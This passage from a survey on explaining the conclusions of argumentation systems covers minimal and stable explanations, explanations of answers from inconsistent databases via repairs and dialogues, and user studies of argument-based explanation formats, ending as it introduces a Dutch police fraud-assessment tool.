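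Minimality also gives an empty explanation. The empty set defends c, e and f because nothing attacks them, and they defend a. Liao and van der Torre prove that every argument in the grounded extension has an empty explanation if a semantics satisfies the first three principles and minimality. Borg and Bex's minimal explanations differ because they must defend a directly against its attackers.

An empty explanation makes sense to someone asking which choices the result depends on, since the surfing advice follows without anyone choosing between rival positions, but it is useless to someone who wants to know about the rain. The conflict between minimality and direct defence is general. In a chain of five arguments, each attacking the next, direct defence requires the third argument to explain the fifth, while minimality leaves the fifth with no explanation. Each of Dung's standard semantics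 can satisfy all six principles other than direct defence, so a designer who also wants direct defence may have to give up minimality.

Root is more useful when there are choices, as in Liao and van der Torre's example of the diner and the red wine. Both methods explain the wine by the choices of meat and a taxi. The diner also drinks water, and will not have cola with red wine. Direct explains the water by the wine, which rules out cola, and by the choice of water itself. Root explains the water by the choices of meat, taxi and water.

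The paper also explains the choice of wine by meat alone or by a taxi alone. These explanations appear to violate the paper's own principle of indirect defence, because choosing meat does not answer the objection about driving.

### Explanations that survive new facts

The methods described so far explain a conclusion from a fixed set of facts, but in a legal dispute the other side can introduce new facts. For example, Australian federal law normally lets people withhold an old conviction that counts as "spent", but makes an exception for bodies that vet people who want to work with children. "The conviction is spent" therefore explains why someone may withhold it, but this explanation fails if it emerges that such a body is asking.

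Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, therefore look for facts that support a legal conclusion whatever else comes to light. They use defeasible logic, in which a theory (F, R, >) consists of facts F, rules R and a ranking > of the rules. Rules can have the facts in F as conditions, but no rule may have such a fact or its negation as its conclusion, so these facts can enter a case only as evidence. The facts F are a stable explanation of a conclusion L if two conditions hold:

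1. F is consistent, and (F, R, >) supports L.
2. For every larger consistent set of facts F′ that contains F, (F′, R, >) also supports L.

Rotolo and Sartor adapt an example from Australian commercial law. Engaging in credit activity is normally a violation, unless the person has a credit licence. If the regulator has banned them, it is a violation even with a licence. Credit activity alone explains a violation, but this explanation is not stable, because evidence of a licence would reverse the conclusion. Credit activity together with a ban is a stable explanation, because no further fact can override the ban under these rules.

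For the defence, "she had a licence" is not stable, because the prosecution might show that the regulator has banned her. It becomes stable if the defence also establishes that the regulator has not banned her, since adding a ban would then make the facts inconsistent. Stable explanations tend to be longer, because they may have to exclude every exception that could defeat the conclusion.

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to argument graphs in a paper also titled *Stable Normative Explanations*. Their definition is stricter in one respect, because the same set of arguments must keep explaining the conclusion as facts are added. Under the earlier definition, the original argument could fail as long as another one took its place. That is enough for a litigant who cares only about winning, but a judge who has to write down the reasons needs the stricter definition.

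Stability is hard to check. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that drawing conclusions in propositional defeasible logic takes time proportional to the size of the theory, but Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete. A single set of additional facts that overturns the conclusion shows that an explanation is unstable, so a program must rule out every such set to show that it is stable. With 20 open questions of fact, each of which could be settled as true, settled as false or left open, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

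Governatori and colleagues conclude that a system that questions users to establish their legal position is not feasible in general without additional heuristics. This is a worst-case result, and practical cases may be easier. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) finds that checking stability in abstract graphs is at least as hard as checking acceptance, but it also shows how to encode the problem for existing solvers, which search the possible combinations efficiently.

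### Brevity and completeness

Borg and Bex look for small explanations because, as they note, people usually prefer simpler ones. But counting arguments ignores the fact that some are more informative than others to a particular user. Suppose the user knows that the gardener has cancelled, but the system doesn't have this information. If the explanation is {c, e}, the user will think that the advice no longer holds and may stay at home. The advice is still right because of the mower, which the system had information about but left out to make the explanation one line shorter.

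A contrastive explanation avoids this mistake if the user asks about the yard work, but the user has to know which objection to ask about. Someone who asks only about the clouds learns that it is the dry season and may never discover that the system considered the grass. Such an omission would be a serious fault in a legal decision, which, as Rotolo and Sartor observe, must specify why its reasons prevailed over the reasons to the contrary. Even a sufficient set of defenders does not meet that standard on its own, because it does not name the objections.

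A dispute tree is a better default because it includes every direct objection and a reply to each. It could also show how many other replies there are and let the user open them. For the surfing advice, this would add only "and one other reason" after the mention of the gardener. For the argument with five objections and three replies to each, it would show the five objections with one reply each, and the user could open the other ten replies.

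If the graph contains only defeats, even that would, like DeLP's trees, leave out any attack that failed because of a preference. None of these methods can restore such an attack to the explanation, because they all select from a graph that no longer contains it.

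## How are answers explained when the stored facts contradict each other?

DeLP can reason with conflicting rules, but its facts and strict rules must be consistent. Large databases are often inconsistent, especially when they combine several sources. For example, one source may list Ann as the manager of the beach café and another may list Ben, although a café can have only one manager.

Classical logic is useless on a knowledge base that contradicts itself, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *Formalizing and Studying Dialectical Explanations in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (Arioua, 2016) gives the standard proof. Suppose Ann both is and is not the manager. Then "Ann is the manager or the sea is dry" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But Ann is not the manager, so the other part must be true, and the sea is dry. The same steps prove any statement,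 so every query and its negation both get the answer "yes".

### Four ways to answer from repairs

The usual approach is to assume that the rules are correct and that some of the stored facts are wrong. Experts write and check the rules, while the facts are far more numerous and change often. Some rules are constraints, which forbid a combination of facts, such as one café having two managers. A repair is a set of stored facts that violates no constraint, even after the system adds everything that follows from the rules. The set must also be maximal, meaning that adding any other stored fact would violate a constraint.

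Suppose the café's knowledge base has three facts: Ann manages the café, Ben manages it, and it sells ice cream. One rule is that a café with a manager is staffed. There are two repairs. One keeps Ann and the ice cream, and the other keeps Ben and the ice cream. A system can answer queries from them in four ways:

- **Brave:** the query must follow from at least one repair.
- **AR:** the query must follow from every repair.
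- **ICR** (intersection of closed repairs): the system first adds to each repair everything that follows from it by the rules. The query must then follow from what these enlarged repairs have in common.
- **IAR:** the query must follow from the stored facts that all the repairs have in common.

| Query | Brave | AR | ICR | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ann manage the café? | yes | no | no | no |
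| Does anyone manage the café? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is the café staffed? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Does the café sell ice cream? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each repair has a different manager for the café, so the two share no fact about who manages it, but both imply that it is staffed. AR and ICR always agree about named individuals and differ only on queries like "does anyone manage the café?"

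Answering "yes" to "is the café staffed?" assumes that one of the two sources is right. If Ann and Ben have both left, the café may have no manager, but no repair represents this case because each repair keeps as many facts as possible. Of the four methods, only IAR is safe here, but it gives fewer answers.

### Why arguments can explain database answers

In this setting, an argument consists of a consistent set of stored facts and a claim that follows from them by the rules. It attacks another argument if its claim contradicts one of the other's facts. This reverses DeLP, where arguments can challenge the defeasible rules but not the facts.

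Croitoru and Vesic proved that the repairs match the preferred extensions one to one. Each preferred extension contains exactly the arguments whose facts all come from the matching repair. It follows that a query gets the answer "yes" under ICR exactly when it is sceptically accepted under preferred semantics. Arioua, Tamani and Croitoru (2015) build on this consequence in *Query Answering Explanation in Inconsistent Datalog+/- Knowledge Bases*. They use the looser definition of sceptical acceptance, which allows floating conclusions such as "the café is staffed" or the earlier claim that John is not a widower.

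This result means that a database answer can be explained with arguments. A repair may contain millions of facts without indicating which ones matter, while an argument contains only the few that bear on the query. However, the equivalence guarantees only that the arguments lead to the same answer as the repairs. A database system may have computed that answer by another method, so the arguments can correctly show why the answer holds without showing how the system found it, whereas DeLP's trees show both.

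### Causes and conflicts

A simpler kind of explanation lists only facts. *Explaining Inconsistency-Tolerant Query Answering over Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, by Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué, defines a cause of an answer as a consistent set of stored facts that yields the answer and contains no unnecessary facts. A conflict is a set of facts that together violate a constraint but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed.

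Their example is an academic whom the database lists as a postdoc, a junior professor and a senior professor. She also advises a student and teaches three courses. Postdocs and professors all have PhDs, and anyone who advises a student is a professor. No postdoc is a professor, and nobody holds both professorial ranks. There are three repairs, one for each job title, and she advises the student only in the two where she is a professor. The explanation depends on the kind of answer:

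| Answer | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brave "yes" | One cause | She may be a professor, because she advises a student |
| AR "yes" | A minimal set of causes, at least one of which is in each repair | She has a PhD, because she is a postdoc or she advises a student |
| IAR "yes" | A cause that is not involved in any conflict | She teaches, because she teaches the first course |
| AR "no" | A consistent set of facts that contradicts every cause | She may not be a professor, because she may be a postdoc |
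| IAR "no" | Facts that between them contradict every cause, even if they also contradict each other | Her PhD is in dispute: "postdoc" contradicts the causes that make her a professor, and "advises a student" contradicts "postdoc" |

A query can have a great many explanations. "Does she have a PhD and teach something?" has 36 under AR, because each cause can use any of the three courses. With ten courses it would have 1,100, built from only 14 facts. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest showing the explanations with the fewest causes, or listing the facts that appear in every explanation (here, only that she is a postdoc) and those that appear in at least one.

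They also worked out how hard these tasks become as the number of facts grows. The results are for DL-Lite, a simple logic in which a conflict never involves more than two facts:

| Task | Brave or IAR "yes" | AR "yes" | AR "no" | IAR "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one explanation | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Find a smallest explanation | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
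| Is a fact in some explanation? | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Is a fact in every explanation? | polynomial | NP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial |

Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than any in NP. AR answers are the most difficult to explain because a set of causes has to cover every repair.

For the hard cases, the system translates the problem into propositional logic and uses an existing solver. For each cause, the formula requires keeping at least one fact that conflicts with it. It also forbids keeping two facts that conflict with each other. If these requirements cannot all be met, every repair contains at least one cause, so the answer holds under AR. The causes behind a minimal group of requirements that cannot be met together form an explanation. In the PhD example, ruling out "advises a student" requires keeping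 "postdoc", while ruling out "postdoc" requires keeping one of the facts that make her a professor. Each of those facts conflicts with "postdoc", so these two causes explain the answer.

Bienvenu and colleagues tested the method on a database of more than ten million facts about universities, to which they added up to 351,724 more to create conflicts. Explaining one answer usually took less than 10 milliseconds and rarely more than a second, but finding a smallest explanation could take much longer. For one query under IAR, finding a smallest explanation of 18 facts took about 50 minutes, while finding an arbitrary explanation took less than 10 milliseconds and gave at most two extra facts.

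These explanations leave out the rules. A user who doesn't know that only professors advise students will not see why "advises a student" conflicts with "postdoc". Bienvenu and colleagues focused on facts because they assumed the errors were there, and planned to add the reasoning steps later.

### Explaining with sets of arguments

Arguments can include those steps. The 2015 paper by Arioua and colleagues uses an example about two employees, John and Tom. According to the database, both men work in the finance department and direct it. Tom also directs the web department and supervises John. The constraints are that a department has only one director, that a director's supervisor cannot work in the director's department, and that nobody supervises a manager, defined as someone who works in the department he directs.

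There are three repairs:

1. John works in finance and directs it. Tom works there and directs the web department.
2. John directs finance, and Tom supervises him and directs the web department.
3. John works in finance under Tom, who works there too and directs both departments.

John is an employee in all three repairs, but no single argument for this holds in all of them. "He directs a department" holds in the first two repairs, and "he works in a department" holds in the first and third. The explanation consists of both arguments, each with a tree showing its attackers and the replies to them. Together they form a minimal set of supporting arguments with at least one in every preferred extension, which corresponds to a set of causes that covers every repair.

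The answer to "Does John work in finance?" is "no" because of the second repair. The explanation is an argument against the claim that he works there. John directs finance and Tom supervises him, so if he also worked in finance, he would be a manager with a supervisor.

Arioua and colleagues give a polynomial algorithm for finding one such explanation, although the corresponding task for AR answers is NP-hard. The algorithm is fast because it is given a list of all the preferred extensions. Arioua acknowledges in a thesis that producing this list can be the hard part.

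The 2015 paper uses arguments as explanations partly because of Ye and Johnson's experiment on auditors. The backing given for rules persuaded those auditors, but the paper's arguments don't include such backing.

### Letting the user ask

A set of arguments may not answer the user's question. In a packaging project, experts testing a decision tool did not always understand its output. *Query Failure Explanation in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (Arioua, Tamani and colleagues, 2014) therefore presents explanations as dialogues. In one example, a user asks for everyone who works in the statistics department and is surprised that Linda is missing, since the database lists her there. The system replies with the counterargument that Linda works in accounting.

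The user can then request clarification of how the system reached a claim. Here, Linda uses an office in the accounting department, and by rule people work in the department where their office is. The user can also ask why two arguments conflict, which is called a request for deepening. The system answers with the constraint that nobody works in more than one department.

The user may ask at most two follow-up questions in a row and may not repeat an argument. The explanation succeeds if the user ends the dialogue voluntarily, and fails if the user runs out of arguments for the query. Arioua and colleagues prove that the system always has a reply. The user judges whether the reply helps. Someone who knows that Linda has a joint appointment will see that the constraint is wrong, although the method assumes that only facts can be wrong.

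Another weakness of the dialogue is that a counterargument alone doesn't explain a "no". Under ICR, the answer to whether the café is staffed is "yes", even though every argument for it has a counterargument. The argument based on Ann conflicts with Ben's listing, and the one based on Ben conflicts with Ann's. To explain a "no", the system must show that a single consistent position defeats all the supporting arguments. Arioua's thesis calls such a position a block, and it corresponds to the set of facts with which Bienvenu and colleagues explain an AR "no".

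The thesis turns the search for a block into a game. The proponent puts forward one supporting argument at a time, and the opponent tries to build a position that attacks all of them. In the café example, the proponent starts with "Ann manages the café, so it is staffed". The opponent replies that Ben manages it. The proponent then uses this reply as a new supporting argument: if Ben manages the café, it is staffed. To attack both arguments, the opponent would have to hold that Ann and Ben are both the manager, which is inconsistent. The opponent may go back and try another reply, but there is none that works, so the proponent wins. The game needs no list of extensions, and Arioua proves that it gives the right answer. (Arioua also tested these dialogues on students.)

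*DALEK* (Arioua, Croitoru and Buche, 2016) describes a prototype that holds such conversations. Users can switch between asking for an explanation and arguing with the system. A dialogue manager checks that each move is a permitted reply and that its content is legitimate. It also records what each side has committed itself to and what has been understood. The prototype responds to each move without planning the conversation ahead.

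### Is Victor a researcher?

Ho and Schlobach also explain answers through dialogue, and show the inference steps inside each argument. In their main example, the database has five facts:

- Victor is a teaching assistant on the KD course.
- KD is an undergraduate course.
- Victor teaches the KD course.
- Victor teaches the KR course.
- KR is a graduate course.

Anyone who teaches a course is a lecturer, and anyone who teaches a graduate course is a full professor and therefore a researcher. Anyone who assists on an undergraduate course is a teaching assistant, and teaching assistants cannot be lecturers or researchers.

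The first two facts make Victor a teaching assistant. Either of the next two makes him a lecturer, which is not allowed. A repair must therefore drop one of the first two facts or both of the next two:

| Dropped | Is Victor a researcher? |
|---|---|
| Victor assists on KD | yes |
| KD is an undergraduate course | yes |
| Victor teaches KD, and Victor teaches KR | no |

Ho and Schlobach list six repairs, but only these three meet their definition. Two of the others leave out a fact that could have been kept, and one contains a contradiction. The mistake does not affect the answer. Victor is a researcher in some repairs but not all, so he is "possibly" a researcher. The only fact in every repair is that KR is a graduate course.

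In the dialogue, the proponent argues that Victor is a researcher because he is a full professor, which follows from his teaching KR, a graduate course. The opponent objects that Victor is a teaching assistant because he assists on KD, an undergraduate course. The proponent replies that Victor cannot be a teaching assistant because he is a lecturer, which follows from his teaching KD. The opponent has no new argument and concedes that Victor is a researcher. Users can also see the exchange as a tree of statements, with solid lines for conflicts and dotted lines for inferences.

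Ho and Schlobach say that an explanation must include the fact that Victor teaches KD, and they criticize explanations based on causes and conflicts for leaving it out. But under their own rules, teaching KR already makes him a lecturer, and their table of arguments includes this argument. The proponent could also have answered the objection with the original claim, since a researcher cannot be a teaching assistant either. Without the fact that Victor teaches KD, the database would still have three repairs, and he would still be a researcher in two of them.

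The cause (he teaches KR, a graduate course) and the facts against it (he assists on KD, an undergraduate course) are therefore enough to explain "possibly", but they leave out the chain of rules from teaching KR to being a researcher. Ho and Schlobach also make this criticism, and they are right on this point.

The dialogue can mislead users because it ends with the opponent conceding, which suggests that the answer is a plain "yes". As Ho and Schlobach point out, someone defending the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant could win in the same way. To understand why the answer is "possibly", a user needs to see both dialogues or learn that the opponent's position was also defensible.

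Neither dialogue gives a reason to prefer one position. *An Argumentative Approach for Handling Inconsistency in Prioritized Datalog± Ontologies* (Ho, Arch-int and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to facts ranked by reliability and shows that the preferred repairs still match the preferred and stable extensions. For example, if the university trusted its list of teachers more than its other records, it could discard the repair in which Victor teaches nothing, and he would be a researcher in every remaining repair.

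### Conflicts among three or more facts

Each conflict about Victor involves three facts. For example, he assists on KD, he teaches KR, and KD is an undergraduate course. Any two of these facts are compatible, but all three together are not.

An ordinary attack arrow connects one argument to one other, so it cannot directly represent this conflict among three facts. If the graph had one argument for each fact, no arrows would connect them, and the system would accept all three. One solution is to add arguments that combine facts. "Victor assists on KD, and KD is an undergraduate course" contradicts "Victor teaches KR", so an arrow can go from the combined argument to the single one.

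This works, but it makes the graph larger and harder to read. When three facts conflict, the graph needs six arguments, one for each fact and one for each pair. A conflict among ten facts would need 1,022. The arrows can also mislead. In Arioua's version, "Victor teaches KR" does not attack the combined argument in return, because it contradicts neither of the two facts taken separately. The arrow therefore points only one way, even though none of the three facts has priority. The graph as a whole treats the facts equally, but a user would have to find the other combined arguments to see this.

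Ho and Schlobach instead use collective attacks, in which several arguments jointly attack another, even if none could alone. A conflict among three facts needs only three arguments, with each pair attacking the third. A conflict among ten facts needs ten arguments and ten collective attacks. Each extension correctly leaves out a single fact. For knowledge bases in DL-Lite, where each conflict involves at most two facts, ordinary attacks by single arguments are enough.

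### What the theorems guarantee

Ho and Schlobach prove that their dialogues are sound, meaning that if the proponent wins, the claim really has the status that the dialogue was meant to establish. Each status has its own winning condition:

- **True in some repair:** the proponent answers every attack without taking an inconsistent position. The proponent may repeat an earlier argument to answer an attack, and the exchange stops there instead of going around in circles.
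- **Follows from the facts shared by all repairs:** the proponent answers every attack, and the exchange comes to an end by itself. If two facts simply contradict each other, each side can repeat its own fact forever, so neither side wins.
- **True in every repair:** the proponent answers every attack, and none of the opponent's arguments belongs to any admissible set.

The proofs apply to the graph of arguments raised in the dialogue. They extend to the whole knowledge base only if nobody has left out a relevant argument, which Ho and Schlobach assume.

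Completeness is the converse: for every claim that has the status, there is a dialogue that the proponent can win. This can fail when rules form a loop. Suppose that *P* implies *Q*, *Q* implies *P*, and *P* is a stored fact that conflicts with another stored fact. *P* is true in some repair, but a program looking for an argument may endlessly derive *P* from *Q* and *Q* from *P*. Ho and Schlobach therefore limit their completeness results to knowledge bases in which this cannot happen, such as those whose rules contain no loops.

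Even without loops, the third winning condition is too strict for floating conclusions. A dialogue about whether the café is staffed must start from one argument, based on either Ann or Ben. If it starts from Ann, the opponent can reply that Ben is the manager, and that reply belongs to an admissible set because it defends itself. The same happens if the dialogue starts from Ben. So no dialogue meets the condition, even though the café is staffed in both repairs. Arioua's game handles this case correctly because the proponent can add a second supporting argument.

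Ho and Schlobach have yet to analyse how long their explanations take to compute, or to test them on users.

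## Do people understand argument-based explanations better than simpler ones?

Experiments on argument-based explanations have given mixed results. In some, people who saw the arguments answered more questions correctly, or caught more of a system's mistakes, than people who read something simpler. In others, the arguments made no difference or made people do worse. People's opinions of a format are an unreliable guide to how well it works, because people sometimes prefer the one that helps them less.

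### Is Jude a snake or a puma?

In *An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering*, Hecham, Arioua and colleagues (2017) tested dialogues like those Arioua designed for contradictory databases. They wrote seven small knowledge bases about invented situations, so that students could not rely on what they already knew. One lists Jude as both a snake and a puma, although its rules allow nothing to be both. Under the same rules, snakes wear sunglasses and pumas wear running shoes.

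The answers followed ICR, which relies only on what the enlarged repairs share. One repair keeps the snake and the other keeps the puma, so the answer to "Does Jude wear sunglasses?" is "no". In another knowledge base, a rabbit called Victor needs protective glasses for his job and ordinary glasses for his short sight, but cannot wear both. Under ICR, the answer is "no" for each kind of glasses but "yes" for long ears, because Victor is a rabbit in both repairs.

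One group of students read a one-shot explanation, a single counterargument: "No, because Jude is a puma." The other group read a scripted conversation. Alice objects that Jude is a snake, Bob replies that Jude is a puma, and when Alice doesn't see the problem, Bob explains that Jude cannot be both. The students could not ask questions themselves, so the experiment did not test the benefit of taking part in a dialogue.

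Both groups then answered a new query about the same knowledge base, such as "Does Jude wear running shoes?" The correct answer is again "no". Hecham and colleagues counted correct answers and timed them, with a limit of two minutes per question. All the students were in their first year of computer science and unfamiliar with logic. Different students took part in the two studies:

| | One-shot | Dialogue |
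|---|---|---|
| First study, 84 students | 69.3% correct, 13.4 seconds | 67.1% correct, 13.1 seconds |
| Second study, 38 students | 58.5% correct, 16.6 seconds | 77.3% correct, 11.0 seconds |

The first study found no significant difference in accuracy or time. In the second, the dialogue group was significantly more accurate (p = 0.0012), but the difference in time was not significant.

Hecham and colleagues rewrote the dialogues between the studies, after some students objected that Bob claimed things that weren't exactly true. Bob said that Jude is a puma, but the students had also read that Jude is a snake. Bob was supposed to mean only that there is an argument for Jude being a puma, which is enough to block any conclusion that depends on Jude being a snake. A student who took Bob literally would conclude that Jude wears running shoes, and get the next question wrong. In the second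 study, Bob said that Jude is "possibly" a puma.

In a new closing sentence, Bob also explains that, with neither animal ruled out, it is "safer to assume" that Jude has no sunglasses on. This states the rule behind ICR in plain words, and a student can answer the test question just by replacing the sunglasses with running shoes. Hecham and colleagues credit the improvement to the dialogue format and a clearer statement of Bob's intent, giving the word "possibly" as their example. But the closing sentence, which the one-shot group didn't get, may explain much of the improvement. A fairer comparison would give that group the same information in a single answer: "No, because Jude is possibly a puma, and it is safer not to assume either."

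The one-shot scores are another reason for caution. The dialogue group scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, but the one-shot group scored 11 points lower, and the paper mentions no change to the one-shot explanations. So more than half of the 19-point gap comes from a drop that the new wording cannot explain. Four of the seven correct answers were "no", so a student who always answered "no" would have scored 57%, about the same as the one-shot group. The reported p-value also matches a test that treats all 266 answers as independent, although each student gave seven. If the paper used such a test, the p-value overstates the evidence.

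Still, the students' complaint is useful to anyone who turns an argument graph into sentences. A node in the graph is an argument someone could make, and the system may not accept it. Writing it as a flat statement makes it sound like something the system believes. The opponent in Ho and Schlobach's dialogue about the teaching assistant makes such flat statements.

### Argument maps of a language model's reasons

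In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on rationales, the written reasons a language model gives for its answers. Their program turns a rationale into an argument map, with nodes for the conclusion, sub-conclusions and premises, and arrows for support and objection. Each node shows a few keywords, and users can point at it to see the full sentence or collapse branches they don't want to see. The text version contained the same sentences under headings and bullet points, so the two versions differed only in format.

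The 204 participants were American adults from an online panel. Each saw either maps or text, and worked on either verbal or visual tasks. In one verbal task, participants used a list of someone's activities to work out when that person could have gone to the park. The visual tasks were puzzles in which participants had to find the rules behind a grid of figures. For each of 15 questions, participants answered, read the rationale, and answered again. Five of the rationales supported a wrong answer.

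Those five let Wang and colleagues measure trust calibration, their term for something close to well-placed reliance. The rationales came without an explicit recommendation, so "accepting" one means ending up with the answer it argues for. The table gives the effect of maps compared with text, in percentage points:

| Measure | What it counts | Verbal | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | Right rationales accepted plus wrong ones rejected, out of all rationales | no significant effect | −16.5 |
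| Over-trust | Wrong rationales accepted, out of the wrong ones | −14.4 | no significant effect |
| Under-trust | Right rationales rejected, out of the right ones | no significant effect | +18.6 |
| Error correction | Wrong rationales replaced by the right answer, out of the wrong ones | +12.7 | −23.3 |

Separate measures are necessary because someone who accepted every rationale would score 67% on appropriate trust while falling for every mistake.

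On verbal tasks, the benefit of maps came from the hard questions, where they reduced over-trust by 19.9 points and increased error correction by 18.2 points. Each person saw four hard questions with a wrong rationale, so the drop in over-trust means that each person accepted about 0.8 fewer mistakes on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that maps help only when the reasoning is demanding enough. But each person saw only one easy question with a wrong rationale, which is very little data for ruling out a benefit on easy questions. On visual tasks, maps did harm on both easy and hard questions, so difficulty does not explain why the effect reversed.

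Participants' ratings were mostly the opposite of what the maps' effects would suggest. On verbal tasks, where maps helped, people rated them lower than text for satisfaction (by 0.76 points), usability (0.72) and how much they had learned (0.82). On visual tasks, where maps did harm, people rated them higher than text for satisfaction (0.74), engagement (0.99) and helpfulness (0.68). The exception was mental effort, which people rated higher for maps on both kinds of task, by 0.53 points on verbal tasks and 0.94 on visual ones.

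Wang and colleagues explain the verbal result convincingly. Each node matches a step of the deduction, so people can easily see a wrong step, and seeing one makes them like the system less. One participant complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." An explanation of a bad answer should make people like the system less, but a designer who relied on satisfaction scores would remove this effect.

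Wang and colleagues' explanation of the visual result is less convincing. They suggest that a map replaces the figures with statements about them, which readers then have to match to the picture again. That seems right, and participants asked for highlighting on the images themselves. But they also suggest that the maps gave people a false sense of understanding, since people spent 28 seconds per question with maps and 37 with text. That should have led people to accept more wrong rationales, but they did not do so significantly more often, though they clearly rejected more right ones. Perhaps people got little out of the maps and stuck with their own answers.

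The effect also depended on the reader. Before the tasks, participants filled in a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how inclined someone is to think hard. Among people who scored high, maps reduced over-trust more but also increased under-trust more, so the maps partly made these readers more doubtful in general, even of correct rationales. On verbal tasks, people who scored low showed no reliable difference between maps and text.

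The positive result is the more relevant one for the graphs of a system like DeLP, because a query about surfing or the opera is a verbal task and the maps include objections as well as support. But it may not carry over fully, because each of Wang and colleagues' questions has a single correct answer that follows from the clues, whereas DeLP's answers depend on rules with exceptions and on rankings that a user may dispute. The maps also have no calculated statuses, so participants did not have to understand why an argument was defeated or reinstated.

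Argument diagrams can also be too large to follow easily. Before building the program, Wang and colleagues asked ten people to try a rough version and sketch improvements. Several found the diagrams overwhelming, and one suggested a maximum of three or four layers with three to five nodes in each. Bob's four trees, which have 13 nodes in total, would fit within that limit, but the tree with 2,047 nodes would not.

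### Finding the faulty step

A study of arithmetic found that a graph could improve both performance and satisfaction. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 American undergraduates ten worked solutions to school maths problems. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the faulty step. Each student saw one of four formats:

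| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, and the graph had the largest effect on verdicts (r = 0.51, against 0.32 for interactive text). The students who used the graph also gave it the highest ratings for understanding and overall satisfaction. The time taken did not differ significantly between any two formats.

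The verdicts are a weak measure here, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. Locating the faulty step is a much better test, since a suspicious student cannot pass it by guessing. (The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which must be a slip for at least two of them, so the separate comparisons between formats are safer evidence.)

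It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributed. All three interactive formats had a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity and the question always in view, while plain text had none of these. The accuracy of verdicts did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the colours and summaries, which a designer could add to ordinary text. The graph's arrows represented arithmetic operations and it showed no conflicts between arguments, so the study gives more support for showing the steps within an argument than for showing attacks between arguments.

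### What doctors and readers said they preferred

Other studies have relied on ratings. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, recruited eight physicians from the epilepsy departments of two German hospitals. The physicians read ten real cases of patients who had lost consciousness. The cause was an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological origin. For each case, the physicians gave their own diagnosis and explanation, and then rated three arguments that a program had built from the output of a statistical model:

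- **Attribution-based:** because the patient has features A and B, the diagnosis is most likely epilepsy.
- **Counterfactual:** if features A and B had been different, the diagnosis would most likely be a faint, and if C and D had been different, a psychogenic seizure.
- **Exclusion-based:** features A and B most likely rule out a faint, and C and D most likely rule out a psychogenic seizure.

The physicians rated the attribution-based arguments, the simplest of the three kinds, as the most comprehensible, plausible and complete, on scales from 1 to 5. The completeness result is surprising because the other two kinds also deal with the rival diagnoses. The physicians found none of the arguments very complete, though.

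However, the comparison may have favored the attribution-based arguments. These used the two features that mattered most to the model, but if medical experts had not listed those features as relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues substituted less important ones that the experts had listed. They describe no such filter for the other two kinds. Substituting features that doctors expect tends to make an argument more plausible, but it also makes the argument a less accurate account of the model.

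The physicians also had little need for an explanation. They all gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, and their average confidence was 4.1 out of 5. The study therefore shows how specialists judge an argument for something they already believe, but it cannot show whether the argument would have corrected a mistake.

Most of the physicians would not use any of the three kinds of argument to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they objected that they were not told how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous it was. Their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses. One physician combined this with an appeal to the typical case: "Typical anamnesis and description of the seizure, no indications for differential diagnoses." The exclusion-based arguments also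 rule out other diagnoses, yet the physicians rated them low, so they evidently objected to the template's version of exclusion rather than to the general idea.

In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) compared text, graphs and a chart of feature importance as explanations for a book recommendation. They first interviewed 12 people about an early version of the graph and redesigned it in response. Then 66 people rated all three formats. The text said, for instance, that the system recommended *Howl's Moving Castle* because it resembled three books the reader had chosen. The graph linked books that had readers in common and used colour to show similarities between them.

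Participants liked the graph best, with 29 of the 66 ranking it first and only 13 ranking it last. But text scored significantly higher on what Delarue and colleagues call objective understanding (p = 0.046). They conclude that giving people the explanations they ask for may not be enough.

That conclusion may be true, but this measure is weak evidence for it. "Objective understanding" was the average of how strongly people agreed with three statements about the system. One statement was that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to their earlier choices. People given the text explanation had just read exactly that, so they only had to agree with it. The graph also showed which books shared readers, and someone who studied it carefully might reasonably have attributed the recommendation more to other readers. Usability ratings for text and graph did not differ significantly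 overall, although people who knew a lot about AI rated text higher.

### Trust in a police recommendation

Two large experiments were modelled on a system that reasons with arguments, but they measured trust rather than understanding. The system is a Dutch police online tool that, according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, assesses reports of trade fraud such as fake web shops. Bex (2023) describes its reasoning as computational argumentation. The tool applies rules with exceptions to facts such as payment, non-delivery and a seller's false location, and concludes that the case is presumably fraud. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, include citizens among the possible users of such systems.

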